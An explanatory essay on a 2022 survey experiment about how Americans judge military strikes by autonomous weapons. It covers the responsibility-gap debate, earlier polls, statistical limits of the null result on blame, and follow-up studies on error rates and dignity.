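# Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's experiment on ethical judgments of military "killer robots"

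## Why ask the public about strikes by autonomous weapons?

In 2022 Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of Charles University in Prague published a survey experiment in *Peace and Conflict: Journal of Peace Psychology* on how people judge a military strike when a machine picks the target. The respondents, all US citizens, read a vignette, a short fictional story, about a strike that killed civilians. The researchers randomly assigned each person one version, so that they could trace differences in the answers to differences in the text. The versions varied the weapon's autonomy, meaning how much of selecting and attacking a target the story left to the machine. As autonomy rose, respondents approved less of the strike and thought it less ethical, but the blame they put on commanders and operators did not detectably change.

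An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", and diplomats prefer the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Under the definition in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 article in the journal *Security Studies*, a remote-controlled drone is not autonomous if a human pilot decides which target to hit, even if software handles its navigation, landing and refuelling.

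Some autonomous weapons already exist. *Algorithmic Aversion?* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is roughly a flying bomb that can wait in the air for a target. After launch it detects enemy radar signals and dives onto their source. Once it has found a target that fits its preprogrammed parameters, the people who launched it can no longer call it off. Most of the controversy is about weapons that would have to tell fighters from civilians, which is much harder than matching a radar signal.

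Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At the latest conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

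Public opinion matters in this dispute partly because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty yet covers a practice. The clause dates to the Hague Convention of 1899 and reappears in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Supporters of a ban cite opinion polls as evidence of public conscience, arguing that if most people object to autonomous weapons, using them would breach the clause. Whether polls can show this is open to challenge, and lawyers disagree about what the clause requires. Still, *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes that public conscience has driven negotiations to prohibit other weapons. Public opinion also matters for a practical reason, because a weapon the public won't accept is less useful to the government that owns it.

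### The responsibility gap

Another objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine might wrongfully kill someone and leave nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, named this situation in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He first made the argument about civilian technology, using the examples of office elevators, a Mars rover, a cancer-diagnosis program and Sony's robot dog.

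Matthias starts from the ordinary idea that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose how to act. This works well enough for most machines, because the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on takes over control and therefore responsibility. For example, someone who burns down the house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

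A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it left the factory. Nobody can tell from the numerical weights of a neural network what it will do in a new situation, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. The manufacturer can then no longer specify the machine's behaviour, nor can the operator foresee it. In Matthias's words, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

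We can sometimes accept that nobody is responsible for a loss. If a technician on Earth loses a rover in a Martian sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society absorbs the loss. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, especially those of civilians. In his view, killing people without meeting this condition treats them "like vermin".

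Sparrow then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when a machine does it.

The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

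Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, by analogy with artillery, where whoever orders the barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow accepts the analogy for the weapons that existed in 2007, but argues that it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.

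Sparrow also rules out holding the machine itself responsible. Holding an agent responsible means regarding it as a fit object of punishment. Punishment involves suffering, and no foreseeable weapon can suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's family. The nearest human parallel Sparrow finds is the child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to be in control but understands too little to be guilty. Since the only remaining option is to punish officers for things they could not control, Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

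The argument applies only above some level of autonomy, and Sparrow admits that the boundary is fuzzy. A Harpy, with its fixed parameters, probably falls below it, as artillery does. Someone who accepts every step of the argument could therefore still think that many autonomous weapons a military might field soon create no responsibility gap.

In the best-known reply, *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) accepts that these machines are not moral agents but disputes that this leaves a gap in responsibility. Schulzke points out that armies have always managed subordinates who act on their own through the chain of command, in which each level constrains the level below and shares responsibility for what it does. If an autonomous weapon operates inside that system, its creators and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for its actions to the extent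 that they failed to do what was necessary to prevent the harm.

Schulzke's answer works well whenever someone in the chain of command was careless, and most real disasters probably involve some carelessness. I think the two positions differ logically over cases where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still killed the wrong people, which that answer handles less well.

Armies also may not use the procedures they already have for holding people accountable. Chomanski (2023) raises this doubt in *A Moral Bind?* against a related proposal, under which a person would accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon unpredictably does. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomanski sees little reason to expect more accountability when an autonomous weapon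 is involved, if this is how a military treats a strike that humans ordered. The example weakens any reply that relies on the chain of command, though it also shows that militaries can leave civilian deaths unpunished without autonomous weapons.

All of this concerns who deserves blame. Whom people actually blame is a separate, empirical question that philosophical argument cannot answer, and the answer would not settle who deserves blame. The public might blame a commander whom Sparrow would excuse. The officer would then be blamed even though no one deserved it, which is the unfairness that Sparrow feared. Or people might blame the machine, and commanders might find it easier to order risky strikes.

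### What surveys had found before 2022

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter ran an early test of the claim about public conscience. Human Rights Watch had invoked the Martens Clause in a report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Carpenter surveyed Americans to find out whether they were as hostile to these weapons as the campaigners supposed. About 55% opposed them. Asked to explain their answers in their own words, opponents tended to bring up moral principles, while supporters mostly wanted to protect US forces.

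Larger polls followed. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (Ipsos, 2019) reported the company's online survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018. Across the 26 countries, 61% opposed using autonomous weapons in war, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition was lower in the United States, at 52%, with 24% in support. When Ipsos gave opponents a list of possible concerns, two thirds chose the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% that they would have technical failures.

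The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated at the time, commissioned the poll. A similar survey of 23 countries in January 2017 had found 56% opposed, and Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, concluded from the rise that public sentiment was "hardening". The addition of Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands can't explain the rise, since opposition in those three countries also averaged about 61%. A slight change in the wording of the question might explain some of it. Ipsos also cautions that in ten of the countries, including Turkey (the most opposed) and India (the most supportive), the online samples are more affluent and connected than the population as a whole.

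Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that such figures depended on how much context people had. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked one group a question much like Carpenter's without any scenario, and 48% opposed autonomous weapons while 38% supported them. Other groups read that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons looked more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say that public opposition meant autonomous weapons violated the Martens Clause.

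Carpenter objected to that inference, arguing that researchers steer the answer when they tell people that a weapon works and will save their country's soldiers. In Carpenter's view, they then learn what benefits would lead people to set their moral views aside. Carpenter also argued that the scenarios were one-sided because none of them described a robot malfunctioning or killing civilians.

Horowitz replied in March 2016 that he had never claimed the experiment measured public conscience directly. It tested whether opposition would hold up against the arguments that governments are likely to make, and if it had, that would have been especially strong evidence for the campaigners. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so they may make up an answer to a bare question on the spot. Their answers will also mix feelings about autonomy with feelings about weapons, since a pacifist,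 for example, would oppose a killer robot because it kills. Horowitz had left out scenarios in which autonomous weapons performed worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons by default, and worse performance would presumably only add to the opposition.

Carpenter objected in the comments under Horowitz's post. Conscience in the law of war, Carpenter argued, means what people think is moral rather than expedient, and its purpose is to weigh military necessity against humanitarian concerns. Because the experiment mentioned only the necessity and left out harms such as collateral damage (unintended civilian deaths or destruction), it had in effect asked respondents to "turn their consciences off".

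Carpenter seems right on the narrow point that people's willingness to tolerate a useful weapon does not show whether they think using it is right. But Horowitz's complaint about bare questions is also valid, and it applies to the later Ipsos polls, which told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "moral implications" of these weapons just before asking how they felt about them. Better evidence would require describing a concrete situation, including the humanitarian harm, and separating dislike of autonomy from dislike of killing.

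Carpenter, Ipsos and Horowitz had asked about a type of weapon in general. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's 2022 vignette described a specific strike that had already killed civilians. Only the degree of autonomy changed between versions, so a general horror of war could not explain a difference in the answers. The researchers asked about the strike's ethicality, meaning how morally right or wrong it was, separately from approval, which is close to the distinction Carpenter had insisted on. They also asked how much blame the commanders and operators deserved. The Ipsos polls had shown that many opponents expected autonomous weapons to be unaccountable, but not whom those opponents would blame for actual deaths.

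## How was the 2022 experiment done, and what did it find?

Ondřej Rosendorf was a doctoral student in international relations when the article came out. Rosendorf's master's thesis, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), examined the prospects of a preventive ban. Michal Smetana, who supervised that thesis, heads the Peace Research Center Prague, where Marek Vranka is a researcher.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had their results by 2019. Charles University's publication records list a text, *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Judgements* (2019), with the same abstract as the journal article, *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). The seven-page article appeared in *Peace and Conflict* in May 2022 (volume 28, issue 2, pages 177 to 183). Unless the researchers collected new data in between, their respondents answered in 2019 or earlier, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine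 and the drone warfare that followed.

### Three questions about one strike

The article's public abstract describes the experiment's design and the direction of the results, but not the sample size, recruitment method, scenario wording, answer scales or effect sizes.

Approval, ethicality and blame are worth asking about separately because one person can answer the three quite differently. If a strike on a bomb factory also kills a family next door, someone might think it was morally wrong but still approve of it because the bombs would have killed more people. Another person might find the strike morally defensible but disapprove because it will turn the whole town against the army. Blame is different again because it falls on people, so we can think a road accident terrible without blaming the driver.

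There is a particular reason to expect judgments of ethicality and blame to diverge when weapons are autonomous. Sparrow argues that a killing by a truly autonomous machine is worse because nobody can fairly be held responsible for it, a problem known as the responsibility gap. A respondent who reasoned this way would find the strike less ethical as autonomy rose, but would also blame the commander less. Someone who thinks that whoever sends a weapon into battle is responsible for what it does would blame the commander just as much at any level of autonomy.

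Respondents' approval of the strike and their ratings of its ethicality both fell, but according to the abstract, their blame of commanders and operators "remains constant regardless of the degree of autonomy". So they seem to have shared Sparrow's discomfort with the strike without excusing the officers as he would. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that attitudes to military strikes depend "to an extent" on autonomy, but that ordinary citizens still hold humans responsible for collateral damage, as the ultimate "moral agents".

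Respondents not only approved of the strike less but also thought it was less ethical, which bears on the argument between Carpenter and Horowitz about conscience and expediency. If only approval had fallen, the reason might have been that people thought autonomous weapons were bad tactics. The two answers may not be fully independent, though, since a respondent who gets a bad feeling from a story may rate it lower on every later question.

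### Why did approval fall?

Random assignment shows that something in the text lowered approval, but changing one detail of a story can also change what readers assume about the rest. Someone who learns that a computer picked the target may also assume that the weapon is experimental, makes many mistakes, or was chosen to save money. The measured effect of autonomy includes the effects of any such assumptions.

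Assumptions about mistakes are probably the most important of these. Civilians died in every version, but respondents may still have judged the strike by how risky it looked beforehand. In a later survey for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the same authors found that Americans expect an autonomous drone to misidentify targets more often than a remote-controlled one. A respondent who believes this would see sending the autonomous weapon as more reckless, and could disapprove for that reason alone, without objecting in principle to machines killing people.

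The civilian deaths limit the result in another way. None of the respondents judged a strike that hit only its intended target, so the experiment can't show whether autonomy makes a successful strike less acceptable. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites psychological research finding that people tolerate errors by humans much better than errors by machines, so the vignette may have tested autonomous weapons in the situation where people accept them least.

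For example, suppose that 60% of people approve of a successful strike whichever weapon carries it out, but that after civilian deaths, 40% approve if a human chose the target and 25% if a machine did (these numbers are invented). An experiment that described only strikes with civilian deaths would show a 15-point penalty for autonomy, but not that the penalty disappears when the strike succeeds. Testing for this would take at least four versions of the story, so that each weapon succeeds in one and kills civilians in another.

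Some evidence counts against such an extreme picture. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and automation. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The survey's categories did not depend on whether a strike had gone wrong, so people probably dislike autonomy even when no civilians have died. However, the survey measured support for types of weapon use, which may differ from moral judgments of a particular attack.

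*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the fall in ethicality. Its 307 respondents, in the United States, Japan and Germany, read that a pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers. Some read that the pilot was human and others that it was an AI system, but both groups rated the act about equally wrong. This may be because the bombing was a clear war crime, which respondents found so wrong that the nature of the pilot could add little, whereas people disagree more about collateral damage.

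### How much does constant blame prove?

The experiment did not detect a difference in blame between the groups. How much we can learn from this null result depends on how small a difference the experiment could have detected.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a study compares two groups of 100 people each. It uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The smallest true difference that it has an 80% chance of detecting is then roughly

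2.8 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.4 standard deviations.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% chance. If people rated blame on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, 0.4 standard deviations would be 0.6 points.

If autonomy changed blame by only 0.2 standard deviations, a study of this size would detect the change less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take almost 400 people in each group. Even if the two groups' average ratings were identical, the 95% confidence interval would include true differences of up to about 0.28 standard deviations in either direction.

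The experiment detected a fall in approval, but it could still have missed a similar fall in blame. With 100 people per group, for example, a drop of 0.30 standard deviations in approval would be statistically significant, while a drop of 0.25 in blame would not. To show that autonomy affects blame less than approval, researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

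Showing that blame stays the same is harder still. Researchers have to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Without one, failing to detect a difference does not justify saying that blame "remains constant". The authors were more careful about a different null result in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, where they warned readers not to conclude that responsibility did not matter to people at all.

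Even if autonomy didn't change the average blame placed on commanders, it could have changed how people reasoned. Some respondents may have blamed a commander less for having less control over what the weapon hit, while others may have blamed the commander more because choosing to give up that control seemed reckless. These opposing judgments could have cancelled out in the average.

The operator's job also changes with autonomy. The operator of a remote-controlled drone picks the target, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may do little more than launch it. If people blame both equally, they blame the second operator as much for doing less. This would fit the authors' reading, since it suggests that people look for a responsible human even when that human had little to do with the fatal choice. Sparrow considered it unfair to blame someone in that position.

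### Who else might people blame?

The larger problem for the "moral agents" reading is that the abstract mentions blame only for commanders and operators, not for the machine or the company and programmers who made it. Respondents could have blamed the machine without blaming the commander any less, so we can't tell from the ratings for humans whether they did.

Many members of the public apparently don't find it absurd to blame a machine, though philosophers tend to. Kneer and Christen asked how morally responsible the AI pilot was for the soldiers' deaths, and the average answer was above the midpoint of the scale. If the 2022 respondents felt the same way, they did not see humans as the only moral agents involved. They might have blamed the machine and still thought that "ultimate" responsibility rested with whoever deployed it. Ratings of commanders and operators alone can't show whether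 they thought so.

In one of the later surveys for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 55% of Americans said it would be harder to assign moral responsibility for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for those caused by a remote-controlled one, and 57% said the same of legal accountability. This is compatible with the 2022 finding, since people can be less sure who is responsible in general and still blame the commander in a specific story. But it suggests that the public sees some of the problem that worries the philosophers. A fairer conclusion from the 2022 experiment would be that greater autonomy did not detectably reduce the blame people placed on the humans involved.

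### Reception

The article has received little attention, mostly in brief citations. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites it alongside Carpenter's survey and an Ipsos poll as evidence that ordinary citizens would disapprove of autonomous weapons, and again to support the point that advocates of a ban use such public opinion. Neither citation is about blame, arguably the more original of the two findings.

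Kneer and Christen don't cite the 2022 experiment, although they also tested whether people blame a commander differently when a machine does the killing. Jungherr and colleagues list four earlier empirical studies of attitudes to autonomous weapons and military AI in a footnote, but not this one.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a detailed critique. The closest to a challenge is Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer's *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), which found that Americans blame a drone's operator less as the drone becomes more autonomous. A University of Houston thesis, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, found instead that the public tends to blame the human element whatever the level of autonomy. Neither abstract presents its study as a replication of the 2022 experiment. Zwald and colleagues also say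 that there is little research on these questions, and that the designs of earlier studies tend to make their conflicting results impossible to compare.

One limit of the experiment is that all the respondents were US citizens. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka addressed this in a later study with Anja Dahlmann, in which they also surveyed people in Brazil, Germany and China. The Peace Research Center Prague noted in its summary of that study, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, that nearly all experiments on the subject had the same limit.

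## Is disapproval of autonomous strikes fixed, or does it depend on their error rate?

An objection to autonomous weapons is contingent if better technology could remove it. For example, the Patriot missile defence system has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, but such errors would no longer be a reason to oppose autonomous weapons if the machines made fewer of them than people do. That could happen, since a machine can carry more sensors than a soldier and doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. A non-contingent objection, such as the view that it is wrong for a computer to decide who dies, would apply even to a machine that always picked the right target.

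The responsibility gap can be either kind of objection. A rule holding the commander responsible would close the gap if all we want is for someone to answer for the harm, whether or not they were at fault. But if we think, as Sparrow does, that it is unjust to punish people for what they couldn't control, such a rule would be unjust to the commander.

When pollsters give opponents a list of reasons, many choose objections that would hold however well the weapons worked. A 2020 Ipsos poll repeated the pattern of the earlier one. Stop Killer Robots reports that 66% of opponents objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, while only 42% worried about technical failures. But ticking a principle on a list is easy. A harder test is to offer people a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a human and see whether they still refuse it. The result matters for the 2022 finding that approval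 and perceived ethicality fell as autonomy rose, because a fall that rests on worries about performance should shrink as the weapons improve.

### Offering people a more accurate machine

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a test of this kind for *Algorithmic Aversion?*. They surveyed 999 American adults through the online platform Prolific between 7 and 9 June 2022. They set quotas for gender and party, but 63% of the sample had a degree, compared with 48% of the population.

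Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated task force against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria, and that intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village. The commander could send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Either would keep UN troops out of danger, but civilians might be mistaken for insurgents. Respondents then said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

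Four of the groups also read a percentage risk that each drone would misidentify its target, supposedly based on data from previous operations, while the control group received no further information. The researchers deliberately kept these percentages low, because people might see a strike with a high chance of killing civilians as indiscriminate whichever drone carried it out. They took some guidance from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on US drone strikes, in which roughly one in eight of those killed was a civilian.

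| Group | Information about the drones | People | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None beyond the general warning | 216 | 7% |
| Equal risk | Both equally likely to misidentify civilians | 202 | about 13% |
| Equal risk and responsibility | The same, plus a statement that officers would be held accountable | 189 | about 16% |
| Unequal risk | Remote-controlled drone modestly more likely to misidentify civilians | 188 | about 61% |
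| Highly unequal risk | Remote-controlled drone much more likely to misidentify civilians | 204 | about 66% |

The 7% is the authors' own figure. The other percentages are estimates that follow from the odds ratios they report. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds in one group must be multiplied to get the odds in another. The authors report 2.011 for equal risk against control, 10.24 for unequal against equal risk, and 1.241 for highly unequal against unequal risk. Multiplying step by step and turning each result back into a percentage gives:

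- Equal risk: 0.075 × 2.011 ≈ 0.151, and 0.151/1.151 ≈ 13%
- Unequal risk: 0.151 × 10.24 ≈ 1.55, and 1.55/2.55 ≈ 61%
- Highly unequal risk: 1.55 × 1.241 ≈ 1.92, and 1.92/2.92 ≈ 66%

Because the 7% is rounded, these estimates could be off by about two points. The share of people choosing the autonomous drone rose less than fivefold, from about 13% to 61%. The odds ratio of 10.24 is larger because it compares odds, not shares.

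That is still a very large jump for a survey experiment, given the modest difference in risk. I think the form of the question explains part of it. Respondents could answer "neither", but the survey then made them pick a drone anyway, so their choices show which way they leaned but not how strongly. When the risks are equal, someone with a faint preference for a human pilot gives the same answer as someone who finds killing by computer abhorrent. A small advantage in accuracy is then enough to win over everyone whose preference was faint. The 61% also doesn't mean that most people approved of an autonomous strike, since some who chose it may have disliked both options.

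About a third of respondents stuck with the remote-controlled drone even when it was much more likely to hit civilians. They are the most likely to object to autonomous strikes regardless of error rate, because they accepted a greater danger to civilians to keep a human in charge, though some may not have believed the numbers. The two groups with unequal risks did not differ significantly (p = 0.308). If we take the 61% as given, the result is compatible with a figure from about 56% to 74% in the highly unequal group, so a larger accuracy advantage might still persuade more people.

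The equal-risk result is less robust than the others. It is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.034), but it does not hold when the researchers exclude respondents who failed a question about the risk percentage they had just read, or when they weight the sample to resemble the US population.

### What people expect of the machine

Telling people that the risks are equal presumably reduces disapproval of the autonomous drone because they otherwise assume it is riskier. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka showed the control group's scenario to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risk of target misidentification. The average estimate was around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

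The less risky people thought the autonomous drone was relative to the other drone, the more likely they were to choose it. Each percentage point in its favour multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.036. Closing the 18-point gap would therefore multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or about 1.9, close to the 2.011 produced by the equal-risk message in the main experiment. The match may be partly luck, since the 1.036 is only a correlation. The message probably also made both drones seem much safer than people had assumed, in addition to closing the gap between them.

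The explanations that respondents wrote in their own words also suggest that disapproval depends largely on error rates. Most of those in the control group who preferred the remote-controlled drone gave reasons related to errors. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet", which suggests that the objection could disappear if the technology improved. A smaller number objected on principle, like the respondent who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". This is nearly the reverse of the Ipsos ranking, in which the moral objection came first, so the apparent basis of public opposition depends a good deal on whether people choose reasons from a list or give their own.

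Even if such expectations explain part of the fall in approval in 2022, correcting them would probably not have eliminated it, because most people in the later experiment preferred the human pilot even at equal risk. But the 2022 experiment asked people to judge a strike after it had killed civilians, while the later one asked them to choose a weapon beforehand. Someone might choose the more accurate machine in advance and still condemn its strike more harshly than a pilot's if it kills civilians.

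### Ethicality without dignity

The best-known objection that doesn't depend on how well the weapons perform is that killing by algorithm violates human dignity. On this view, the machine treats its victim as a data point, can't understand what taking a life means, and can't respond to an appeal for mercy. Critics reply that the concept of dignity is vague, that human soldiers often fall short of the same standard, and that it may not matter to the victim whether a person or a machine fires the missile.

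A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed the same 999 people again, and 836 responded. The researchers measured concern for dignity by averaging three answers. Respondents said whether "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also read about an autonomous execution module for prisons and said whether it would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously.

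People more concerned about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but this association was no longer significant in the two groups where the autonomous drone was more accurate, or in the weighted sample. The measure is also questionable, because agreeing that only humans should kill humans is almost the same as rejecting the autonomous drone, whatever the person thinks about dignity.

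A further survey asked 1,037 Americans to compare the two drones directly, which separated ethics from dignity more clearly. In it, 41% said that being killed by the computer program was less ethical than being killed by the human pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Nobody in the main experiment had used the word "dignity" when explaining their choice. So many people do see something morally worse about the autonomous drone, but they don't seem to describe it in terms of dignity, as campaigners prefer to.

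The authors then tested which of eight perceived differences between the drones predicted people's choices. The risk of misidentification, the chance of accomplishing the mission, and ethicality did, but dignity did not. This analysis used only 160 people, though. If about 7% of them chose the autonomous drone, as in the main experiment, the authors were trying to separate eight influences with only about eleven people choosing that drone.

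The result for ethicality is also hard to classify. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that the autonomous drone was more likely to kill innocent civilians than a human who could "make the moral choice not to fire". This objection is about both error and conscience, and a survey that scores the two separately has to divide it between them.

### Would accountable officers help?

To test whether people oppose autonomous weapons because they fear that nobody will answer for mistakes, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told one of the equal-risk groups that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable if the strike killed civilians unlawfully. This made no detectable difference to the share choosing the autonomous drone (odds ratio 1.219, p = 0.484). With groups of this size and a baseline of 13%, the true share could have been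 from about 10% to 24%. The researchers repeated the comparison in the survey of 1,037 people and again found no significant effect.

Most respondents in that survey thought responsibility was harder to assign for the autonomous drone, but they were no more or less likely than the other respondents to choose it. In the main experiment, only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. Most people seem to recognise the problem when a researcher raises it, but it isn't why they object to the weapon.

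The promise was also weaker than it looks. It covered the strike whichever drone carried it out, so it gave the autonomous drone no particular advantage. It also applied only to unlawful killings, and a commander who takes every reasonable precaution may break no law when the machine hits the wrong people, which is the case that worries Sparrow. A simpler explanation, which the authors mention, is that respondents may already have assumed that somebody would be held accountable. That would fit the 2022 finding that blame of commanders and operators did not detectably fall as autonomy rose.

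### What follows for a ban

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that restrictions on autonomous weapons may be hard to sustain. If the weapons prove better than human-operated systems at telling civilians from fighters, they write, "the public will support them". Horowitz's 2016 experiment had already shown that opposition weakened when the weapons seemed more useful to the military. In the new experiment, the benefit was fewer civilians hit by mistake, which is much harder to dismiss as expediency.

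Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka do not think this makes regulation pointless, because the technology may never outperform human judgment and some of the aversion seems not to depend on the error rate. They advise campaigners to combine arguments about accidents with arguments about the immorality of automated killing, since a campaign that relied on accidents alone would lose its case if the machines improved.

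I think the phrase "will support them" is too confident. The respondents received a clear comparison of error rates and had little reason to doubt it. In a real war, the public would hear such figures from the military that wanted to use the weapon, and critics would dispute them. The experiment shows what people prefer if they accept that the machine is more accurate, but most of the difficulty might lie in convincing them that it is.

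### Beyond the United States and Boko Haram

Like the 2022 experiment, the 2023 article had only American respondents. Its enemy was also a terrorist group, which may have made people more willing to accept any weapon. *Mind over Metal* (February 2026), the authors' study with Anja Dahlmann, addressed both limits with a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the information about targeting risk and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

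According to the Peace Research Center Prague, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. Sensitivity to error rates therefore extends beyond the United States, which makes it more plausible that expectations about errors would also lower approval of an autonomous strike elsewhere. This does not show that the 2022 results would repeat abroad, because testing that would require asking people in other countries to judge a strike that had already killed civilians.

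In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, fully autonomous lethal force was the least supported military use of AI in every country, but in several countries people judged a specific autonomous system less harshly than their stated principles would suggest. British respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, averaging 6.13 on a seven-point scale. Yet they rated the appropriateness of an AI-controlled defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 3.89, just below the midpoint of 4. The averages for Germany (4.15), France (4.42) and Italy (4.65) were above the midpoint, though people there endorsed the principle just as strongly.

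Some respondents may have felt that switching on a defensive system is enough human control. Others may sincerely hold the principle but not apply it to enemy units on a battlefield. Roughly a quarter to a third of respondents in these four countries did not rate the system, so many of them probably had no settled view.

People who rejected lethal autonomy on moral grounds rated the autonomous defence system lower, although this attitude barely predicted support for the six military uses taken together. How beneficial people thought AI was for society predicted their rating of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral opposition did. This suggests that moral objections that don't depend on outcomes contributed to the fall in approval in 2022, but that general feelings about AI may have contributed as well. The survey did not measure objections that do depend on outcomes,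 so we can't tell from it how many people would change their minds about a more accurate weapon.

Some moral objections to autonomous weapons may depend on the weapons' outcomes, so better engineering could answer them. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) ask separately whether people hold their view as a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent nature or its outcomes. In their 2020 working paper, they call two of the resulting types of reaction "moral instinct" and "moral outcome". A person of the "moral outcome" type might be morally outraged by autonomous weapons because they kill civilians, and lose the outrage if the weapons stopped killing civilians.

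In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but opponents differed in their reasons and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. So respondents who called the autonomous strike less ethical in 2022 may have objected to machines deciding to kill, or to the recklessness of using an error-prone machine near civilians. Both are moral judgments, but greater accuracy would address only the second.

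## Do other experiments also find that human blame stays the same?

Some experiments do, but others find that human blame falls or rises. In the 2022 experiment, respondents' blame of commanders and operators did not detectably change with the weapon's degree of autonomy. Other researchers have asked about people in quite different positions, such as a soldier who hands the fighting to a robot or a general who sends out an aircraft, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

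The political scientist James Igoe Walsh ran an early experiment of this kind for *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015). Critics had warned that autonomous weapons would make it harder to hold anyone accountable for failed missions and civilian deaths. Walsh's respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when a machine had chosen the target, but they also held the weapon's designers and programmers responsible. The finding about leaders agrees with the 2022 result. The finding about designers and programmers suggests that an experiment that asks only about commanders and operators will miss some of the blame people assign.

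### Less blame for operators and soldiers

Zwald and colleagues' results conflict most directly with the 2022 finding, because their respondents blamed drone operators less as autonomy rose. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public, they varied how much control the human or the machine had and measured blame for a mistake that killed civilians. Both teams surveyed Americans about civilian deaths, so neither nationality nor the type of harm easily explains the difference.

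Autonomy had little effect on respondents' trust in the system's reliability, so greater confidence in the machine does not seem to explain why they blamed the operator less. Interpersonal trust, the kind we normally place in people, fell along with blame. The abstract doesn't give the size of the fall in blame. If it was modest, the 2022 experiment could have missed an effect of the same size.

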